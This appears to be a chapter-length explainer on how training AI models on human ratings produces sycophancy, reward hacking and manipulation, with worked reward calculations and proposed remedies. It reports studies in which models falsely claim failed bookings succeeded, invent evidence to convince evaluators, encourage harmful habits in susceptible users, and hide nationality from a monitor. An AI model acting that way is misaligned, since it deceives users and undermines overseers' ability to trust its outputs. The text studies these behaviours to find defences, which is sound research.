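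OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the numbers were good and users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

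The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. The test therefore shared a weakness with the reward, like a second judge from the same model family as the first.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

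Neither post gives a measurement of sycophancy before or after the update, or a test of which change caused it. The posts are good evidence that a release process can miss sycophancy, but only suggestive evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused it.

OpenAI also noted that one default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and promised to let users choose from several. That would help with the gap between what the average rater prefers and what an individual user wants. But training on each user's own ratings could make sycophancy worse. When many people's ratings are combined, opposing views partly cancel out, whereas a single user's ratings consistently favour agreement with that user. OpenAI had already seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

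### What agreeable models do to their users

The problem extends beyond one update. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases where the forum had judged the poster at fault.

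The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of these cases. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home because there were no bins. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

The models also responded to statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When they explicitly took a side, they affirmed 47 per cent of these statements. But they typically took a side in only about 1,400 of 6,560 replies, and in the rest they neither endorsed nor condemned the act.

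Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects of such agreement. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed their own conflict in a live chat over eight turns.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with human-like or machine-like wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
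| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare participants who got agreeable replies with those who got critical ones. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after an agreeable one. Participants rated a reply lower when they knew an AI had written it, but it was no less persuasive.

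Participants trusted the agreeable models more and were 13 per cent more willing to use them again. They often called these models "objective" or "fair", even when the models only repeated the users' views. A reward based on their ratings would therefore encourage replies that flatter people while seeming impartial to them.

These experiments have no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from criticism. They measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, and those intentions may fade. It is unclear whether agreement misled people in the live chat, because nobody knew who had been right. In a preprint of the study, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately chose ambiguous situations, so refusing to apologise may sometimes have been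 reasonable. The evidence of harm is clearer for the imagined conflicts, where the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

### The cues people use to recognise a human

Human-likeness ratings have the same problem, because a text can seem human without resembling what people write. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or a machine had written short self-descriptions like those in profiles for job applications, dating sites and holiday lets.

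In the three main experiments, participants were right between 50 and 52 per cent of the time. Paying them for correct answers didn't help much, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right. But they agreed with one another more often than chance would predict, so they seemed to share some of the same wrong ideas. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that influenced these judgments with the features that actually distinguished the two kinds of text:

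| Feature | What readers took it to mean | What it actually indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | Machine |
| Repetition | Machine | Machine |
| Grammatical mistakes | Machine | Human |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Machine | Human |
| Writing in the first person or about family | Human | Neither |
| Greater length, or a focus on the past | Human | Neither |

They then trained classifiers to predict the participants' guesses and used them to select machine-written profiles that people would take for human. New participants judged 65.7 per cent of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7 per cent of the human-written profiles. The classifiers predicted individual guesses correctly only about 58 per cent of the time, but that was enough to exploit readers' mistakes.

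The models in this study date from the time of GPT-3, and both the clues and people's beliefs about them have probably changed. The choice of reward still matters, because a discriminator learns from records of who wrote each text, while a reward model trained on readers' guesses also learns their misconceptions. If the shop used such guesses, its generator might start writing "My mum has the same kettle". Readers may take that as a sign of a human writer, but a good discriminator would penalise it because the staff never write it.

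### Whether people want human-like replies

Even a reply that truly resembles human writing may not be what a user wants. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human-like a text's tone is by comparing how likely it is to follow "he said" or "she said" with how likely it is to follow "it said". For a text $s$, the score is roughly

$$T(s) = \log\frac{P(\text{he/she said } s)}{P(\text{it said } s)}.$$

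GPT-2, an early language model, supplies the probabilities. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it.

The researchers applied this measure to five collections in which people had chosen between replies. In all five, the preferred replies were slightly less human-like on average. The difference was largest, at about 4 per cent, in a collection with many questions about contested values.

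These averages don't prove that tone influenced the choices. In one pair, a model answered a question about its age with "i am 30 years old", while the preferred reply said that it came from an AI. People may have chosen that reply because it was true.

A more direct test compared an ordinary model with a version of it trained to sound less human. People preferred the less human-like version's answers on 40 per cent of the prompts and the original's on 36 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who liked the less human-like answers found them clearer and more concise, and some objected to an AI pretending to be sorry. Others preferred the original because it was friendlier. This suggests that individuals disagree but that people have no strong preference overall.

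Automated tests can also favour one side of that disagreement. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found that the chat questions in RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models, treat more human-like replies as correct. In one case, a reply that opens with "Sure, I can help with that!" is marked better than one that just answers the question. A developer who chose a reward model by its score on those questions could reward pleasantries that users don't need.

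### The cost of warmth

A friendly tone can make answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies using supervised fine-tuning.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 points on trivia. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

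Other explanations don't account for much of this. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but correcting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points. They did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to cause the problem.

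The experiment shows that a developer who trains for warmth because raters like it may make the model less accurate without seeing the drop in standard tests. It doesn't show that ratings cause the errors, because no raters took part in the training. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method of making a model warm has this effect, and asking for warmth in the system prompt had a smaller, less consistent effect. They suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, might help, but they didn't test this.

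### Rewarding a model for claiming to have feelings

Human-like answers can also include claims that nobody knows how to check. *When AI Says It Feels* describes training five models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?" An unmodified copy of each model scored the answers, giving higher scores to those that sounded more human. The researchers also trained each model with the sign of the reward reversed.

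A 4-billion-parameter model trained to sound human said yes when asked whether it felt anxious that its existence would end. The reverse-trained version said it had no consciousness or emotions. Both answers reflect what the reward favoured, so neither is evidence about what, if anything, the model feels, and the researchers don't claim that it feels anything. The human-like models still said they were AI systems when asked directly.

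The effect on accuracy was small. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the human-like versions scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower than the reverse-trained ones. But they did better, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, on questions that tested whether a user's opinion would influence the answer. These figures compare the human-like and reverse-trained versions with each other, so they don't show how either differs from the original model.

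That small improvement contrasts with the result for the warm models, which were more likely to accept false beliefs. The training questions here covered independence and having a will of one's own, which may have made the models more likely to commit to an answer. So whether human-likeness increases sycophancy may depend on which human qualities the judge rewards.

### Where human-like outputs are useful

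Sometimes the user needs human-like output. Gul and colleagues' simulated users would be a poor test of an assistant if they didn't behave like people. The small, human-like edits in Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment are probably easier for a programmer to review than full rewrites.

The evidence is more limited for conversation. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found that greetings were an exception to the general pattern. The preferred replies were about 3 per cent more human-like, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also cite earlier research in which people wanted more empathetic language when seeking emotional support.

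A human-like tone also doesn't necessarily make bad advice more persuasive. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts, replies written in a warm, human-like style influenced participants' judgments no more than machine-like replies with the same message. Their judgments depended instead on whether the reply took their side. A developer could therefore keep a natural tone and focus on making the content honest, though the experiments on warmth suggest that training for one can affect the other.

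The shop's owner may reasonably want replies in the staff's style, to keep a consistent voice. Jakesch and colleagues worry about readers who don't know they are dealing with a machine, and propose giving AI systems a recognisable "accent" so that people can tell. The shop could instead label its chatbot as AI and keep the staff's tone, but the experiment with attributed replies suggests a label alone wouldn't protect customers from flattery.

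### Bringing ratings closer to what people want

One possible remedy is to ask for ratings later. A week after the complaint, the shop could ask the customer whether the reply had helped. In its first post on GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no results in either of its posts.

Delayed ratings have their own problems. Few customers may answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. The advice may also have changed what the customer thinks. If a chatbot convinced a customer that they were right to shout at the courier, they may still believe it a week later and rate the chatbot highly.

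Outcome measures record what happens rather than asking for an opinion. The shop could record whether the new lid arrived and whether the customer had to write again about the same problem. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the share of participants who apologised revealed an effect that their quality ratings did not. That supports using outcomes to check a model, but it doesn't show that training on them works. A generator could also exploit them, for instance if its unhelpful replies made customers give up and stop writing.

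Expert checks can catch problems that ordinary users don't notice. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers' unease was a better guide than the A/B test, and OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when the metrics look good. But this is only one case, and people know about it because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI doesn't say in its posts how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble.

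Asking raters about things they can see may also help. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people to say who had written a profile, the answers were right 51.7 per cent of the time. A separate group only marked which profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, and a simple rule based on those marks identified the author correctly 58.8 per cent of the time. The shop could likewise ask its raters whether a reply states when the lid will arrive, then check the date against its own records.

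To test for sycophancy, developers can adapt the method of Ibrahim and colleagues and add a false belief or a mention of sadness to questions with known answers. The shop might test its generator with "I'm having an awful week, and I'm sure the guarantee covers dropped kettles." If the guarantee doesn't cover them, the generator should say so, however upset the customer is.

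## When the generator learns to manipulate its raters

The rating errors in the previous section came from tastes and blind spots that raters had before they read any outputs. Training can also produce outputs that change the rater.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, raters already believed the popular error, and training amplified their mistake. Now suppose the shop's raters have no opinion about which lids fit a kettle, and a reply persuades them by citing a safety notice that doesn't exist. The reply is manipulative because it gets its rating by changing what the raters believe, notice or feel instead of by doing the task well. An honest explanation also changes beliefs, but it gets its rating by explaining well.

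This definition doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training responds only to the rating.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) groups manipulative outputs by whether they affect people's beliefs, engagement or decisions. The invented safety notice affects beliefs. A reply that keeps a customer chatting until they forget about the refund affects engagement, and one that talks them out of asking for it affects a decision.

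### When reward favours manipulation

Training favours manipulation when the generator can produce it, when it scores higher than attempting the task honestly, and when raters seldom catch it. For example, a customer might ask a shop's chatbot to get a new lid delivered by Friday. The generator can try to book a courier, which works with probability $s$. Raters give a score of $g$ for a successful booking and $f$ for admitting that the booking failed. The generator can also falsely claim to have booked the courier. The rater catches this with probability $c$ and gives it nothing, and otherwise gives it $g$.

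Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies that make the false claim. With the KL penalty from earlier sections, the best trade-off makes false claims more common than honest replies when

$$(1-c)\,g - \left[s\,g + (1-s)\,f\right] > \beta \log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The left side is the extra reward for the false claim, and the right side is the cost of moving away from the starting model. Take $g = 0.9$, $f = 0.3$, $s = 0.4$, $c = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.02$ and $p = 0.001$. The false claim earns 0.81 on average and an honest attempt 0.54. Changing any one of the three conditions reverses the result:

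| Case | Extra reward | Cost | Does training favour the false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.27 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Starting model makes the claim once in a million replies | 0.27 | 0.28 | No |
| Bookings succeed 90% of the time | −0.03 | 0.14 | No |
| Raters catch 30% of false claims | 0.09 | 0.14 | No |

The third row is too optimistic if the generator can see whether a booking has failed. It can then report real successes honestly and make the false claim only after a failure, when an honest report earns just 0.3. A more capable generator fails less often, but it has the same incentive to make the false claim when it does. If we ignore the KL penalty, raters would have to catch more than $1 - f/g$, or two thirds, of the false claims to remove that incentive.

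They could also give honest failures a better rating. With $f$ at 0.6, catching a third of the false claims would be enough. But the generator would then gain less from succeeding, so it might give up on difficult bookings.

### The robot hand

An early example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which established training on human comparisons. The paper applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to video games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips, which covered less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions with its environment.

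OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the evaluators couldn't tell this from a real grasp because they saw the scene from a single angle.

The hand misled the evaluators, but nothing suggests that the system had any notion of a camera or a viewer. Appearing to grasp the object was presumably easier than grasping it, and the evaluators couldn't tell the difference. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth.

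### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same thing happens with text. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgments of such arguments or on general chat preferences. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which stood in for the simple tests that people tend to write.

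The researchers then hired 35 people to check the answers and 10 students to check the programs. Each person had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. They could consult the passage or run the program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
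| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The arrows show the change from before to after reinforcement learning. After training, people approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly ever more correct. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and made more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program, but the evaluators' tests caught only the original model's mistakes.

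Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

### What the criticism changes

Wen and colleagues called this behaviour unintended because they believed they had used a standard training process. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models were never given the passage. The generator was given only its beginning, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

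The generator could rarely succeed honestly, and the judge had almost no way to catch a false argument. Under the inequality, these conditions strongly favour manipulation.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer generator and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed around 50 in the original experiment. When they kept the newer set-up but cut the passages again, accuracy barely rose above chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference. But the reward hacking didn't return, which suggests the original result also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

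They reran only the version with the general reward model, and they didn't repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same flaw, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argue that many companies shorten texts in training, and that real raters don't have time to check a long article. The second point fairly describes many raters, so the study tests what happens when a judge can't check the facts. The human results are still evidence on that question, but they are weak evidence about training with a well-informed judge.

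### Treating susceptible users differently

A generator usually has little information about paid raters, but a user's messages can reveal a lot about that user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings supply the reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds, with other language models playing the users. The conversations covered personal problems, risky decisions, politics and travel bookings.

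Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with ordinary safety training. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim the booking had gone through or to raise doubts about the trip.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then had only 2 per cent of the users reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged the harmful habit in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the background information gave other clues instead of describing the users as gullible.

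Some invented ratings show why so few users are enough:

| | Rating for sound advice | Rating for encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users (2%) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Other users (98%) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Giving everyone sound advice scores 0.792 on average, encouraging everyone scores 0.214, and encouraging only the susceptible users scores 0.802. A developer would hardly notice a rise of 0.01 on a graph, but in a conversation with a susceptible user, encouragement scores 0.5 higher than sound advice.

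Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the change. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Written reasoning was no safeguard either. When the researchers had the model reason before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The main weakness is that language models simulated all the users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give similar feedback. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these models are also from 2024.

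*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides newer, suggestive evidence from real users. They tended to give favourable thumbs ratings to conversations with Claude that were classified as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the data don't show that users approved because of the disempowering part.

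### How far current models can move people

The generators in the two training studies were small. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive much stronger models are, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants in the first three experiments rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again.

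The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than they did. After further practice against the AI, the debaters who returned still trailed it by 4.1 points.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

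Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

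These results suggest that current models could manipulate raters if training rewarded it, and that raters might not notice. They don't show that training on ratings would produce manipulation, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade, and persuasion can be honest.

The effect on attitudes also faded. Among people recontacted after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading offers little protection in training, because raters usually judge an output right after reading it.

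### Giving raters more time and better tools

The simplest kind of remedy is to show evaluators what they had been missing, as the white lines did in the robot experiment. Chandna and colleagues' rerun supports the same approach with text. Its judge was a reward model rather than a person, though, and because both the judge and the generator got the full passage, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the better-informed judge. The shop could likewise put the courier's records next to every reply that mentions a delivery.

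Tools don't help much if raters use them in ways the generator can exploit. The programmers who served as raters in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, but they relied on a few simple tests that the trained model's programs tended to pass. When the researchers rewarded the generator for correct outputs instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Giving raters more time would probably help as well, though Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits. But checking 250 replies takes 12.5 hours at three minutes each and 125 hours at half an hour each.

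Limiting the length of replies would take less effort. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that shorter replies would be less persuasive, but the researchers measured attitudes, not how accurately people rate. Shorter replies also leave out true information along with false.

### Checking a random sample

Instead of checking every reply carefully, the shop could check one in 20 at random and penalise any false claim it finds. Suppose these audits always find the truth. A false claim after a failed booking then earns 0.81 when nobody audits it and $-P$ when somebody does. To make it pay less than admitting the failure, the shop needs

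$$0.95 \times 0.81 - 0.05\,P < 0.3,$$

so $P$ must be above 9.4, more than ten times the best possible rating.

Rare, large penalties make training erratic. With groups of eight replies, about two thirds of the groups would contain no audited reply. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also cancel most of the penalty's size, so a team that relies on audits should omit that division, as Damani and colleagues did.

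Audits can also measure how common manipulation is, although rare cases are easy to miss. If 2 per cent of customers get manipulative replies, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 per cent chance of including none. The shop could include more conversations with customers who seem upset or unusually trusting.

The auditor also needs better evidence than the rater had. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who look through a few outputs can be misled in the same way as their evaluators. Neither they nor Williams and colleagues tested random audits.

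### Assistants that point out flaws

Another model could criticise each reply before the rater judges it, or two models could argue opposite sides. Wen and colleagues mention both as possible remedies but test neither. They note that most research on such assistance hasn't measured whether it helps with subtle, misleading errors.

Even a fairly good assistant may not be enough. Suppose it exposes half of the false bookings raters would otherwise miss, raising the share they catch from 10 to 55 per cent. A false claim then earns $0.45 \times 0.9$, or about 0.41, still more than the 0.3 for admitting failure. An assistant rewarded for convincing raters can also learn to mislead them, as the helpers in Christiano's proposal can.

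Developers should test an assistant on errors that arose in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It recognised flawed code almost perfectly when the code came from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on code from their own programming model.

### Filtering the feedback

Williams and colleagues tried to fix the feedback by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, even if the user had given a thumbs-up. They also tried giving GPT-4o-mini a list of principles, having it rate harm from 1 to 5, and using the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid.

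Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter had more trouble recognising. In conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A stronger filter might do better today, though it would still leave in any harmful replies it failed to recognise.

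Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data worked less well. Even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in conversations about personal problems. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

A more cautious option is to give user feedback less influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of publicly available chat characters, reports that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, but rarely for a useful clarifying question. The developers used these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This limits how strongly training optimizes for user feedback,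 but the same biases can still affect the ranking.

### Rewarding each step before its results are known

Some manipulation takes several steps. Suppose a customer rates a shop's chatbot at the end of a conversation, and the courier expects to deliver a lid the customer ordered in two weeks. If the chatbot first says that lids usually take six weeks, the customer will be delighted to hear "two weeks" later. The first message raises the rating by changing what the customer expects.

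Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes the incentive for such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it:

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) credits it only with

$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to make that estimate without seeing what actually happens.

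Suppose an overseer who can see the courier's estimate gives the honest first message 0.6 and the misleading one 0.5. The customer's final rating is 0.6 after the honest message and 0.9 after the misleading one. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training prefers the misleading message, by 1.4 to 1.2. With MONA, the final rating doesn't affect the first message's reward, so training prefers the honest one, by 0.6 to 0.5. The method resembles Christiano's approval-directed agents and his rule that Arthur should consider only the current round.

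Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without that information. In the third setting, a simple grid world, an agent given ordinary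 training learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, but an agent trained with MONA didn't.

The overseer's estimates have to be independent of real outcomes. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried basing them on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The model learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the problem returned. This is another reason not to train on the delayed ratings and outcome measures from the previous section, since they would reward the generator for influencing what happens between its output and the rating or measurement.

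MONA reduces performance because the generator won't learn a good plan that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They recommended closer monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they had developed MONA for much more capable ones.

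It also does nothing to prevent manipulation within a single step. A generator can still earn approval by flattering the overseer or misleading them about what that step will achieve. Most of the shop's complaints need only one reply, so the shop would probably gain more from showing its raters the courier's records.

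## Whether being indistinguishable from a human makes a system safe

The shop's staff would almost never manipulate a customer, so a good discriminator should penalise a generator that does. If the same were true of every kind of harmful output, rewarding human-likeness would make a system safe as well as natural. *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a forum post written when adversarial training worked on images but not yet on text, proposes using this reward to make AI safe.

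The proposer worries that a highly capable AI could lie to or manipulate whoever reads its answers. The proposer's earlier idea of limiting the AI's computing power wouldn't rule this out, because a harmful answer can take little computation to produce. The proposer therefore calls for a system that solves problems the way a person would.

### Two AIs, one checking the other

In the proposal, the generator must answer a question well enough to have a better than even chance of satisfying a human judge, and it gets no extra reward for exceeding that threshold. It also tries to make the answer look as if a person wrote it. The discriminator assumes the answer is correct, so the generator isn't penalized for solving a problem most people can't.

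The discriminator has more computing power than the generator, which should make it hard to fool. The generator's output goes only to a text terminal or to the discriminator, and its goals cover only the question at hand. The test doesn't have to take place, as long as the generator answers as though it will. The proposer argues that a dangerous answer would stand out because people don't write such answers, so the generator has no reason to do anything but imitate people.

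One commenter calls the idea good but not new. This is presumably Christiano, since the commenter claims to have written the essays on mimicry that another commenter had linked. The scheme is close to his game between Arthur and Eva, but it has no Hugh who changes how he works.

### Whether the generator needs a separate goal

Another reply argues that there is "literally no reason" to give the generator a separate goal of solving the problem. The discriminator can simply compare its answers with successful human attempts. With $s$ for success, the ideal score becomes

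$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y \mid s)}{p_{\text{human}}(y \mid s) + p_{\text{gen}}(y)}.$$

A wrong answer never appears among the successful attempts, so it scores zero, and the generator can match people only by answering correctly.

This depends on the discriminator recognising wrong answers, which the one in Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment seemed unable to do.

Dropping the separate goal also has a safety advantage. If the reward depends only on resemblance to human output, a harmful answer that the discriminator fails to flag scores no higher than an ordinary one. A reward for satisfying a judge can give the harmful answer a higher score, as happened with the false courier booking in the previous section.

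Neither version helps much with problems that people can't solve. Christiano, who presumably wrote the reply, points out that if people almost never succeed, imitating them won't give a good result, and if they sometimes succeed, developers can train on the successes. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, the shop would need 4 million attempts to collect 4,000 demonstrations. He prefers bootstrapping, where people produce better demonstrations with help from earlier versions of the system.

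The proposer's fallback is to imitate what a person could produce after a year's work. But then the discriminator needs examples of such work or has to predict what it would look like.

### The argument in three premises

The case for safety depends on three premises:

1. The people whose outputs the system imitates are safe.
2. The discriminator notices every difference that matters between those people and the system.
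3. The system behaves the same way outside the situations used in training.

If all three are true and training continues until the discriminator does no better than chance, the system should be about as safe as the people it imitates.

"Indistinguishable" needs an exact meaning here. Take a set $\mathcal{F}$ of discriminators, all of which see the same information, and draw situations from the same source as in training. With equal numbers of human and generated outputs, the generator is indistinguishable to within $\varepsilon$ if

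$$\Pr[f \text{ labels an output correctly}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } \mathcal{F}.$$

When discriminators can't tell a system's outputs from a human's, that result applies only to the discriminators used, the information they had and the situations tested. A stronger discriminator might find a difference, and so might one that is given more of each conversation.

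The discriminator usually doesn't see the generator's internal activations, so two generators that write the same replies for different reasons get the same scores. Showing it the activations wouldn't work, because people have no comparable activations to show, so their presence would reveal which replies came from the machine. A separate monitor could instead search the activations for plans that no employee would make.

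### Whether the people are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not take control of humanity and then let everyone die. They point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human.

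A critic can reply that no one has ever held such power, so we haven't seen what a person would do with it, and that some people would surely use it to dominate the rest. Defenders can answer that even a tyrant would rarely want everyone dead, and that many imitators would probably exist at once, so no single one would suddenly gain power over all the others. These answers suggest that extinction is less likely, but they don't rule out tyranny.

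Some shop employees steal, and most make mistakes, so a perfect imitator would do both at the same rate. It can still do more harm than an employee because it can write far more replies. An employee who writes 100 replies a day on 250 days a year, and insults a customer once in a million replies, would insult someone about once in 40 years. A generator that answers a million customers a day and insults them at the same rate would do so about once a day.

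### Why changing can be easier than detecting

The main objection in the thread is that making an important change to a distribution can take far less computation than detecting it. The generator needs only one way to make the change, but the discriminator has to consider every way the outputs could differ meaningfully.

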